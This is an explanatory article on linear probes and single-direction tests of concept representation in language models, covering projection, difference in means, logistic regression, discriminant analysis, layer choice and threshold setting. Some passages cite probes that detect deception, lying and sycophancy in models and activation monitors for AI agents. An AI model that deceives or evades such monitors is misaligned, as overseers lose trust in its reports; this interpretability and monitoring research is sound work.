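# Testing whether a language model encodes a concept along a single direction: projection, threshold and what separation shows

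## What the test measures and which claim it is meant to support

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes on the way to its output. One standard test concerns a single concept, such as whether a text is in French or whether a word refers to a woman. The researcher picks a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers, reduces each internal state to one score along that direction, and sets a cut-off. If texts with the concept mostly score above the cut-off and texts without it mostly score below, the researcher reports a high accuracy and often concludes that the model "represents the concept linearly". That conclusion can mean several things, some of them far stronger than the accuracy supports, because the accuracy measures only how often the cut-off classifies texts correctly.

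### From a text to a verdict

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every position using that list and the lists at earlier positions, so by the middle of the stack the list at the word "bank" differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation, written h. It usually has thousands of entries, or coordinates, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

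A direction in this space is a list w with as many entries as h, scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. The score is the dot product w·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because w has length 1, w·h is also the projection of h onto w, meaning the position where a perpendicular from the point h meets the line through w. The test classifies h as positive if w·h is above a chosen threshold t.

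Take an imaginary model with only three coordinates, the concept "refers to a woman", the direction w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the threshold t = 1. If the activation at "queen" is (2, 5, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is above 1, so the verdict is positive. Four words give this result:

| Word | Activation h | Score w·h | Verdict at t = 1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | (2, 5, 1) | 2.0 | positive | yes |
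| duchess | (0.5, −3, 2) | 1.9 | positive | yes |
| duke | (1.5, −2, 0.5) | 1.3 | positive | no |
| king | (1, 5, −0.5) | 0.2 | negative | yes |

The test classifies three of the four examples correctly, an accuracy of 75%. With the threshold at 1.5, it classifies all four correctly. The two classes are therefore linearly separable, meaning that some direction and threshold put each class on its own side. Projecting onto w keeps one number per example and discards everything at right angles to w. Here that includes the second coordinate, which ranges from −3 to 5 but doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero.

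The direction need not line up with any single coordinate. Each coordinate is the output of one artificial neuron, and if every neuron encoded its own concept, the directions for different concepts would all be at right angles to each other. In practice they are not, and they mostly do not line up with individual neurons, as Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* explains, so researchers look for directions that mix many coordinates.

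### A linear probe is a projection with a threshold

Many papers report the same test as a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, adds a constant, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. With weights a and constant b, the rule is a·h + b > 0. Subtracting b from both sides and dividing by the length of a, which is positive, gives w·h > t, where w = a/‖a‖ and t = −b/‖a‖. For example, a probe with weights (3, 0, 4) and constant −5 has a weight vector of length 5, so w = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and t = 1, which is the rule in the table.

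The usual refinements still compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Logistic regression uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a probability, but the probability passes one half exactly where the sum passes zero. A probe with two outputs, one for "yes" and one for "no", picks the larger, so its answer depends on the sign of their difference, which is also a weighted sum. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, compared several ways of fitting a direction, some of which first look for a subspace of several dimensions, and found that each of them ends in a single score of the form w·z + b, where z is the activation with its coordinates rescaled. The methods produce different values of w and b but use the same kind of rule.

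For a yes/no concept, "linearly separable" and "separable along some direction" mean the same thing. A paper that reports a linear probe with 95% accuracy and then adds that the concept separates along a single direction has reported the same finding twice. Every linear probe for such a concept uses a single direction, whatever the model is like inside, so finding one doesn't show that the model stores the concept compactly.

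Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear classifiers to examine the layers of image classifiers, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. They also found that a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% on the input to 2% on the network's random features.

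In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called a concept's direction a "concept activation vector". It is perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between, say, photographs of striped objects and random photographs. For two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, they described the vector as a one-dimensional subspace and the projection onto it as a measure of which concept fits an image better. The threshold test only adds a cutoff to this projection. Because a random set of images also yields a vector, they refitted each vector, typically 500 times, and kept only those with consistent results.

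### A direction that works and a dimension of the model's own

Finding a direction that separates a concept does not show that the model keeps the concept on a dimension of its own, meaning an axis along which activations vary with the concept and with nothing else. Klein illustrates this with two scores for restaurant reviews. The first is 1 if a review praises the service and 0 otherwise. The second is the same, plus 0.5 if the review praises the food, so it is 0 or 0.5 for reviews that don't praise the service and 1 or 1.5 for those that do. A threshold of 0.75 separates the two groups perfectly with either score, even though the second score also depends on whether the review praises the food.

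A probe trained to detect one concept can also respond to another that is correlated with it. Klein trained probes for service sentiment on reviews in which the verdicts on food and service agreed 90% of the time. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes that were statistically tied with the best one, rewriting only the food comments moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service.

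A concept can also pass the test when it belongs to a structure with more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 and projected onto the direction that points at Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score about 0.62, and the other days score less. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Tuesday without error, although the model has no separate Tuesday axis and needs two dimensions for the whole week. Chris Olah notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that probing for a property chosen in advance will still find a direction for it in a multidimensional feature of this kind, but that direction is no more special than the infinitely many others.

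A direction can perfectly separate texts with a concept from texts without it and still not be the direction along which the model represents the concept. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, where an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present in the text, from linear accessibility, where a dot product with some probe vector recovers each concept. If a model adds (1, 0) when a text is about cats and (0.6, 0.8) when it is happy, a probe along (1, 0) also responds to happy texts that don't mention cats. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one, so it measures cats alone, but it lies 37 degrees away from the cat vector the model adds.

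A probe can recover a concept accurately even when the concept accounts for little of the activation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated data from two hidden quantities and fed them through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, but the quantities explained only about 20% of the variance of the network's features. The rest was curvature that the probe ignored. After training with a penalty on large weights, the quantities explained 99% of the variance, while probe accuracy stayed the same. In DINOv3, a real image model, probes recovered twelve object positions well (88% of their variance), while the positions explained 18% of the variance of the features. The same measurements have not yet been made on language models, but the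 mathematical point still applies because it concerns wide networks in general.

The test can also miss a concept that the model represents linearly. Garg and colleagues asked how many coordinates a model needs to store m concepts if at most k of them occur in one text. With an unrestricted decoder, the number grows like k·log(m/k). With a linear decoder, it grows at least like (k²/log k)·log(m/k), which is far more when k is large. A model could therefore store concepts as a linear sum but use too few coordinates for a linear probe to recover them. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation, which is correct for the stronger readings of "linear representation".

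### Three senses of "linear representation"

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase itself. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in use:

- **Subspace.** The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man", the difference between "queen" and "king", and all similar differences lie along one line.
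- **Measurement.** A linear probe gives the probability of the concept, for example that the model's output will be in French.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept, for example from English to French output, and leaves other concepts alone.

The threshold test belongs under measurement but is only a coarse version of it. Full measurement requires the score to track a probability, whereas the threshold test checks only which side of t the score falls on. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists linear separability as a fourth notion, because the formal treatment by Park and colleagues does not cover a probe that learns its direction and threshold from labelled examples. The two notions coincide if the learned direction aligns with the concept's own vector, but it may well not. Park and colleagues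 note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up some of the male/female distinction.

Separation does not establish the claim in the subspace sense either. In the table above, a threshold of 1.5 classifies all four words correctly, but the differences between paired words do not lie close to a common line. "Queen" minus "king" is (1, 0, 1.5) and "duchess" minus "duke" is (−1, −1, 1.5), which are about 70 degrees apart.

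The senses meet in one place, a language model's last layer. There the model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so a projection of λ determines their relative probability. This holds for any two words by construction, so the empirical question is whether one direction serves for king/queen, man/woman and all the other pairs. Park and colleagues prove that if one does, the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. They also show that all three senses agree under a particular way of measuring angles, in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They looked for such shared directions in the word pairs of LLaMA-2, a model Meta released in 2023.

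Lee and colleagues object that the proofs apply only to the last layer, whereas studies tend to find the clearest separation in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a probe direction and an intervention vector can differ in layers other than the last. Suppose an engineer doubles the first coordinate of every activation and adjusts the next layer so that the output stays the same. A vector added to the activations then needs its first entry doubled to have the same effect, while a probe needs its first weight halved to give the same scores. Using one as the other is therefore unjustified without a further assumption about how to measure angles. A good probe direction may still work as an intervention, but the only way to find out is to intervene with it.

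### The hypothesis in its strong and weak forms

The individual tests are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space. This formulation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify using linear methods. In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch called it "widely believed folk wisdom" and said he soon stopped asking whether it was true and began asking what it meant.

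Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated two readings. On the strong reading, networks represent all their features as linear directions; on the weak one, they represent some of them that way. (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) has a slightly softer strong form, "all or the vast majority".)

The strong form can be falsified, and the circle of weekdays is evidence against it, at least if "direction" means that every feature has one dimension. Anthropic acknowledged in an update that the 2022 definition combined two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle conflicts with the first idea but can be compatible with the second. Even so, Smith wrote in a later review that "is wrong" would have been a better title than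 "could be wrong".

The weak form is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which features lie along a direction. If a concept turns out not to, a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues add that success in one case does not carry over to others. "Gender" in a study of word pairs such as king and queen is not the same feature as gender bias in sentences about nurses, and a result on one model does not settle the matter for the next. Smith considers the weak form well supported, since researchers find networks with linear directions for some feature without much trouble. That is fair, but a single success is enough to make the weak form true, so it doesn't predict whether the next concept will lie along a direction. A threshold test on one concept can provide another example for the weak form, but no number of such examples establishes the strong form.

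### A claim that a test can refute

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general question with claims specific enough to be shown false. Each claim must name the model, the place in the model (for the threshold test, the layer and token position), the exact definition of the concept, the data, and the tolerance, which is the largest average error that still counts as success. They define a concept as linearly represented if some weights and a constant keep the average error on those data within the tolerance. For the threshold test, average error is 1 minus accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires an accuracy of at least 95%.

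Each item on the list can change the answer. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes in that study reached only 62–75% for "black" and "white" pieces but 99% for "my" and "your" pieces. The experimenters used the same model and games but redefined the concept. The choice of data matters as much. Vector arithmetic on GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

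A claim can meet the definition and still be uninteresting. If only 4% of the texts are in French, a rule that always answers "no" stays within a tolerance of 5%. If the data consist of a handful of words, suitable weights nearly always exist, because an activation has thousands of coordinates to combine. Naming the data and the tolerance at least lets readers see these weaknesses.

Lee and colleagues also require researchers to state whether a claim concerns the formation of a representation or its use. Formation is the path from the text to the activation, and a claim about it concerns whether the concept becomes linearly decodable at a given point in the model. Use is the path from the activation to the output, and a claim about it concerns whether the model relies on that information to produce its answer. The threshold test can confirm or refute a claim about formation such as "at layer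 15 of this model, at the last token, one direction and one threshold tell French from English news sentences with at most 5% error". To support a claim about use, the researcher has to alter the activation and check that the output changes as the concept would require.

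## Finding a direction from labelled examples

To find a direction, a researcher collects words or texts that have the concept and others that don't, runs them through the model, and records one activation vector for each. The researcher then computes a single vector w from the two sets of activation vectors. Some methods subtract one set's average from the other's, some train a classifier, and some find the main axis of variation without using the labels. These methods can produce directions at wide angles to each other.

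### Subtracting one class from the other

The smallest data set is one antonym pair, such as good and bad. The direction w is h(good) − h(bad), scaled to length 1. This takes two runs of the model and no fitting, so it is useful for a first look. But the difference also contains everything else that distinguishes the two words, such as their frequency and other senses.

In the four-word example above, whether a threshold can separate the women from the men depends on which pair defines the direction. Before scaling, the scores along "queen" minus "king" are 3.5 for both "queen" and "duchess", 2.25 for "duke" and 0.25 for "king", so a threshold of 3 separates them. Along "duchess" minus "duke", "duke" scores 1.25, which is between "queen" at −5.5 and "duchess", so no threshold separates the women from the men.

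The usual remedy is to average over many examples. If μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones, the difference-in-means direction is

w ∝ μ₊ − μ₋.

With n independent examples per class, the random part of this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 100 examples per class it is a tenth as large as with one. But averaging doesn't remove anything that correlates with the label. If the positive texts are longer, the direction will partly measure length.

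Researchers often write their examples in pairs, so that whatever the two sentences share cancels when one sentence's activations are subtracted from the other's. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which gives an AI agent a set of interpretability tools, instructs the agent to write 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word carrying the concept. The average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages, so pairing improves the data without changing the formula.

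In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception by putting the same true statement after an instruction that described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. They recorded activations only at the statement, where the wording was identical in both versions. These activations may still reflect the word "deceptive" in the instruction, because each layer uses information from earlier positions.

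*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. The differences in means for six concepts related to metacognition all pointed in similar directions, because a shared signal, meaning roughly "the prompt has been modified", dominated them. Classifiers trained for the same six concepts in Qwen3-235B had directions that were nearly perpendicular to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

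### Training a classifier

Logistic regression chooses weights a and a constant b so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a·h + b))) is close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones. With y = 1 for a positive example and y = 0 for a negative one, it minimises

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], plus λ‖a‖².

The first part is large when the classifier is confidently wrong, and the second keeps the weights small. The direction is again w = a/‖a‖. This method is useful because it optimizes classification directly, so it can use differences in how the coordinates vary together, which subtracting averages ignores.

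The penalty λ affects the direction of the weights as well as their size. If the classes are linearly separable and λ is zero, larger weights always reduce the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the examples nearest the gap. If λ is very large, the direction approaches the difference in means. Logistic regression can therefore give different directions depending on λ, so a paper should state the value it used.

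Such details can matter more than the choice of method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports the AUC of two linear baselines, which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A linear probe trained with the project's own code had a median AUC of 0.814 across data sets, while logistic regression results from earlier work had a median of 0.944.

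Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects the difference in means with a formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies, and how much each pair of coordinates varies together, among examples of the same class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call the plain difference in means a "mass-mean probe" and use this formula as its corrected version.

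They also prove that logistic regression would find the corrected direction with unlimited data if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. The proof first multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2) (whitening), which makes each class's stretched cloud of activations round. The best direction for separating two round clouds of equal size runs from one centre to the other. Converting this direction back to the original coordinates gives the difference in means multiplied by Σ⁻¹.

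Σ is hard to estimate in practice. For activations with 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples than coordinates. The standard solution is to add a small number ε to each diagonal entry, which makes the estimate invertible. As ε grows, the direction moves towards the plain difference in means, as it does when λ grows in logistic regression.

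### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two coordinates. On average, the concept raises the first by 2 and does not change the second, so the class means differ by (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. The classes are Gaussian and equally large, and the threshold lies midway between their mean scores.

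The difference-in-means direction is (1, 0), so the score is the first coordinate. The mean scores differ by 2 and the standard deviation within each class is 1, so the separation d′, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 2. The threshold lies one standard deviation from each class mean. In a normal distribution, 84% of values fall on the same side of such a threshold as the mean, so the accuracy is 84%.

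The inverse of Σ is the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), divided by 0.36. Multiplying it by (2, 0) gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.8), so the discriminant score is the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second. The mean scores still differ by 2, because the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6. So d′ is 2/0.6 = 3.33 and the accuracy is 95%.

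The better classifier's direction is 39 degrees from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, and it puts weight on the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect. That coordinate is useful because it measures the noise in the first. For example, the first coordinate might rise with both the concept and the formality of the text, while the second rises with formality alone. Subtracting most of the second from the first then removes the effect of formality.

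The combination of coordinates that best predicts the label may not point along the concept's direction, as with the probe for cats above. Marks and Tegmark make the same point about truth. If another feature varies independently of truth but its direction is not perpendicular to truth's, the direction found by logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction, which avoids interference from that feature. The difference in means still points along the truth direction because the other feature averages out.

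The gain in accuracy also depends on the noise staying the same. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated in a new set of texts, the discriminant direction would have a d′ of 1.56 and an accuracy of 78%, while the difference in means would stay at 84%. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the corrected version only when the test and fitting statements came from the same data set, and the plain version otherwise.

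Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar pattern in a real model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, one from the developer and one from the user, and predicted from the activation at the last token of the prompt which one the answer would follow. At its best layer, the difference in means reached 81%, logistic regression 92% and the corrected difference in means 97%. These figures are averages of the accuracies on the two classes. A classifier given only a description of the prompt, such as the type of instruction, reached 80%, so the plain difference in means barely improved on it.

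The directions also differed much more than in the worked example. The plain and corrected differences in means had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 across layers, where 0 means a right angle. The three best layers were different, so part of the gap in accuracy may come from the difference in layers.

### Finding a direction without using the labels

Principal component analysis and two-cluster k-means do not use the labels. Principal component analysis gives the first principal component, the unit vector w along which the scores w·h vary most. K-means places two centres among the activations, assigns each activation to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The direction is then w ∝ c₁ − c₀, the difference between the final centres.

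These methods suit cases where labels are scarce or unreliable. They can also provide evidence that the labelled methods can't. If the first principal component separates the classes, the concept is a major source of variation in those activations. But neither method is designed to find the concept specifically. In the two-dimensional example, the first principal component of the pooled data is proportional to (1, 0.55) and has an accuracy of only 75%. It tilts towards the shared noise, whereas the discriminant direction tilts away from it.

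The result has no natural sign either, because projections onto w and −w have the same variance. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that computes the differences within pairs, subtracts their average, takes the first principal component, and then uses labelled examples to decide which end is positive. In this version, the order of subtraction should vary from pair to pair. If it is always positive minus negative, the average is the difference in means, and subtracting it removes the direction the method is meant to find.

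In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that two methods that use no labels, k-means and the first principal component, did about as well as the difference in means. They fitted directions for positive and negative sentiment to adjectives in film reviews built from one template. They then scored ordinary web text with GPT-2 small, took the tokens with the most extreme scores, and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. Measured against those judgements, accuracy was 78% for k-means, 80% for difference in means, 81% for the first principal component and 89% for logistic regression. Little besides sentiment varies in the template reviews, so the main axis of variation is likely to be sentiment. Finding the direction without labels is much harder with more varied texts.

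### Comparisons across many concepts

The largest comparison comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 concepts. For each concept they generated 144 fitting examples, half of them texts that expressed the concept and half ordinary responses without it. They tested on about 72 further examples, including "hard negatives" that used a related word in a different sense. They repeated this at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The averages were:

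| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| First principal component of random pair differences | 0.712 |
| First principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 |

Difference in means and the linear probe do not differ significantly. Wu and colleagues introduced a third method, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Its mean AUC was 0.938, statistically tied with the other two. The ranking of difference in means and the probe changed with the layer. In the larger model, difference in means led by 0.022 at layer 20 and trailed by 0.021 at layer 31.

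The word-count classifier uses none of the model's internal activations, yet it scores within 0.03 of the best methods. The words in the texts are therefore enough to detect much of what the benchmark measures. This makes the benchmark good for comparing detectors but weak evidence about how the model represents the concepts.

Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. They measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positive examples that are detected. At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference in means and from 0.77 to 0.16 for the first principal component.

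Later work has not shown any linear method to be clearly best. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested a new method on one of the benchmark's four settings. It scored 0.937, while difference in means and the linear probe both scored 0.946. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared logistic regression with difference in means on medical texts in several styles. The two nearly tied in all but one style, where difference in means had a higher AUC in all four models, by 0.070 on average.

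Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better than difference in means at detecting deception and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B, but worse at detecting sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They attribute the reversal partly to the data.

Probes that aren't limited to one direction may also perform better. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small neural networks outperformed linear discriminant analysis on examples like those used for fitting, in three language models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

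On this evidence, difference in means is a sensible default when examples are few, because it has no settings to tune and loses little accuracy on typical concepts. But the instruction-conflict study shows that it can miss most of the available signal, so low accuracy with this method alone doesn't rule out that a concept is linearly decodable.

### Choosing the activations

All of these methods require choosing a layer. Tigges and colleagues (2023) found that sentiment directions from layers near the middle of the model carried over best to new text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise found that the best layers for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen models were at intermediate depth.

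A direction fitted at one layer may be of little use at another. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, fitted a difference-in-means direction at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 models. Across the layers around a peak in separation, the directions at the first and last layers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. Directions fitted to two halves of the data at the same layer had a similarity of about 0.97 in most of the models checked, so noise is unlikely to explain the rotation. Henry proposed taking the direction just after the rotation ends. This worked better than taking it at the peak, but the advantage disappeared in a comparison with other layers of similar depth.

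The next choice is which token's activation to use. Only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between true and false statements to find the positions that affected whether the model labelled a statement true or false, and chose the full stop at the end of the statement. When they used the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

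The alternative is to average over tokens. Because the score is a weighted sum, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Taking the highest token score instead is better suited to concepts that appear in only a few words. Averaging can also dilute the signal. Bajwa and Poesio excluded formatting markers that were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes data. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares the last token, the maximum and the mean, and keeps whichever has the highest accuracy on a separate selection set.

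When the model can be wrong about a concept, examples can be labelled with either the correct answer or the model's answer. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) grouped logical arguments by whether the model judged them valid, because they wanted to find the direction that encodes the model's own judgement. Qwen2.5-32B got 82% of the arguments right without step-by-step reasoning, so labels based on actual validity would have differed for nearly one argument in five.

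Centring means subtracting the average activation from every example. It leaves the difference in means unchanged and shifts all scores by the same amount, so only the threshold moves. Centring matters for a probe without a constant term, because its threshold is fixed at zero. Marks and Tegmark use such probes and always centre their data.

Scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that a few coordinates with very large values don't dominate. This changes the difference-in-means direction. Each coordinate's weight on the original activations becomes its mean difference divided by its variance, as in linear discriminant analysis with uncorrelated coordinates. Dividing by the within-class standard deviations has no effect in the two-dimensional example, where both are 1 and the useful information is in the correlation. Scaling also changes the result of logistic regression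 when there is a penalty on the weights.

### Splitting the data three ways

A researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the best one will overstate the accuracy on average, because the same test data is used to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% at every layer and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent measurements would be around 86% on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

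The solution is to divide the examples into three sets. The first is used to fit the direction, the second to choose the layer, token position, penalty and threshold, and the third to measure the final accuracy once. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) split 600 trials into three sets of 200 this way. After choosing the layer, they refitted the probe on the first two sets together, which gave it more data and left the final set untouched. When they repeated the procedure with different random seeds, the chosen layer changed in 10 of 16 models.

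The third set matters more in some cases than in others. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of twelve layers with a layer chosen on separate data, and found that accuracy differed by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. For models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found an average difference of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen that layer on the test data.

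If examples are split at random, related ones can end up in different sets, and the probe can then score well by recognising material from the fitting set. To prevent this, both members of a pair should go in the same set, as should all sentences about the same fact or word. The averages and standard deviations used for centring and scaling should come from the fitting set alone.

The selection set also has to resemble the material that the final claim is about. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examined published probes for lying on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. For two of the probes, the standard selection procedure picked layers 4 and 5. At those layers, the probes separated lying from honest responses weakly or hardly better than chance on most of the other test sets.

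## Setting the threshold and scoring the separation

Projecting an example onto a direction gives it a score, but its classification also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In the four-word example above, moving the threshold from 1 to 1.5 raised the accuracy from 75% to 100% without changing the direction.

### Ways to choose a threshold

The simplest threshold is zero, which makes sense only after centring. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used it on 25 models. They centred the activations, took the difference in means between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and classified a sentence as grammatical if its score was above zero. Centring puts zero at the overall average, which is halfway between the class means if the classes are the same size and closer to the larger class's mean otherwise. If 10% of the examples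 are positive, zero is only a tenth of the way from the negative mean to the positive mean. With means two standard deviations apart, 42% of normally distributed negatives would then score above zero.

Accuracy at this fixed threshold was generally lower than on the standard behavioural test, which checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Li and Kim also compared the probe's scores within each pair, which needs no threshold. Scored this way, the probe was up to 13 percentage points less accurate than the behavioural test, mostly in small models, and up to 7 points more accurate in larger ones. Ranking two sentences in a pair is easier than classifying each one against a fixed threshold, because whatever the two sentences share cancels out.

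A researcher who has not centred the data can compute the midpoint as t = (m₊ + m₋)/2, where m₊ and m₋ are the mean scores of the two classes. This threshold treats both kinds of error as equally bad and works best when the scores spread equally in both classes. Suppose both classes are normally distributed, the positives have twice the standard deviation of the negatives, and the means are three of the negatives' standard deviations apart. The midpoint then misclassifies 7% of the negatives and 23% of the positives.

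Another option is to sort the scores, try a threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores, and keep the one with the fewest errors. This assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. But the chosen threshold depends on how common the concept is in the data used for the search, and when there are few examples, changing one of them can move the threshold a lot.

The last common method sets the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate, the share of negative examples that score above the threshold. It needs only negative examples. *SLAM* (2026), a method for marking a model's text so that software can recognise it later, uses a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of unmarked text. If those scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of unmarked texts score above it. If the scores might not be normally distributed, a researcher can instead set the threshold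 at the score that the chosen share of negative examples exceeds.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) sets thresholds for classifiers that block dangerous requests so that they refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of user chats. Nearly all of these conversations are presumably harmless, so the refusal rate approximates the false-positive rate without any labeling.

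### Why the threshold needs its own data

If a researcher picks the threshold that works best on the test examples, the reported accuracy tends to be too high because the choice partly reflects chance patterns in those examples. The same is true of a layer picked that way. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this bias by drawing samples from a large database and choosing the best cut-off score separately in each one. On average, the detection rate came out 6.4 percentage points too high with 100 people per sample and 1.8 points too high with 1,000. The share of healthy people classified correctly hardly changed.

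A separate set for choosing the threshold removes this bias, but it has to be large enough. Suppose a researcher wants at most 5% false positives and uses the highest of m negative scores as the threshold. The true false-positive rate exceeds 5% only if all m examples fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95^m. That probability drops below 5% at m = 59. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applied this rule to monitors that read the activations of AI agents. One setting had only 23 independent negatives, for which the probability is 31%, so Gao set no threshold there. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299 negatives and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995.

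The guarantee holds only if the later texts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* deliberately broke this assumption to make the test harder, choosing the threshold on ordinary prompts unrelated to coding and then testing on ordinary prompts that were all about coding.

### Accuracy, ROC curves and AUC

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so it depends on the proportion of positive examples. A rule that always answers "no" therefore scores high when the concept is rare. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so it gives that rule 50% and is better for comparing data sets with different proportions of positives. It can mislead about use in practice, because even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly every text is negative.

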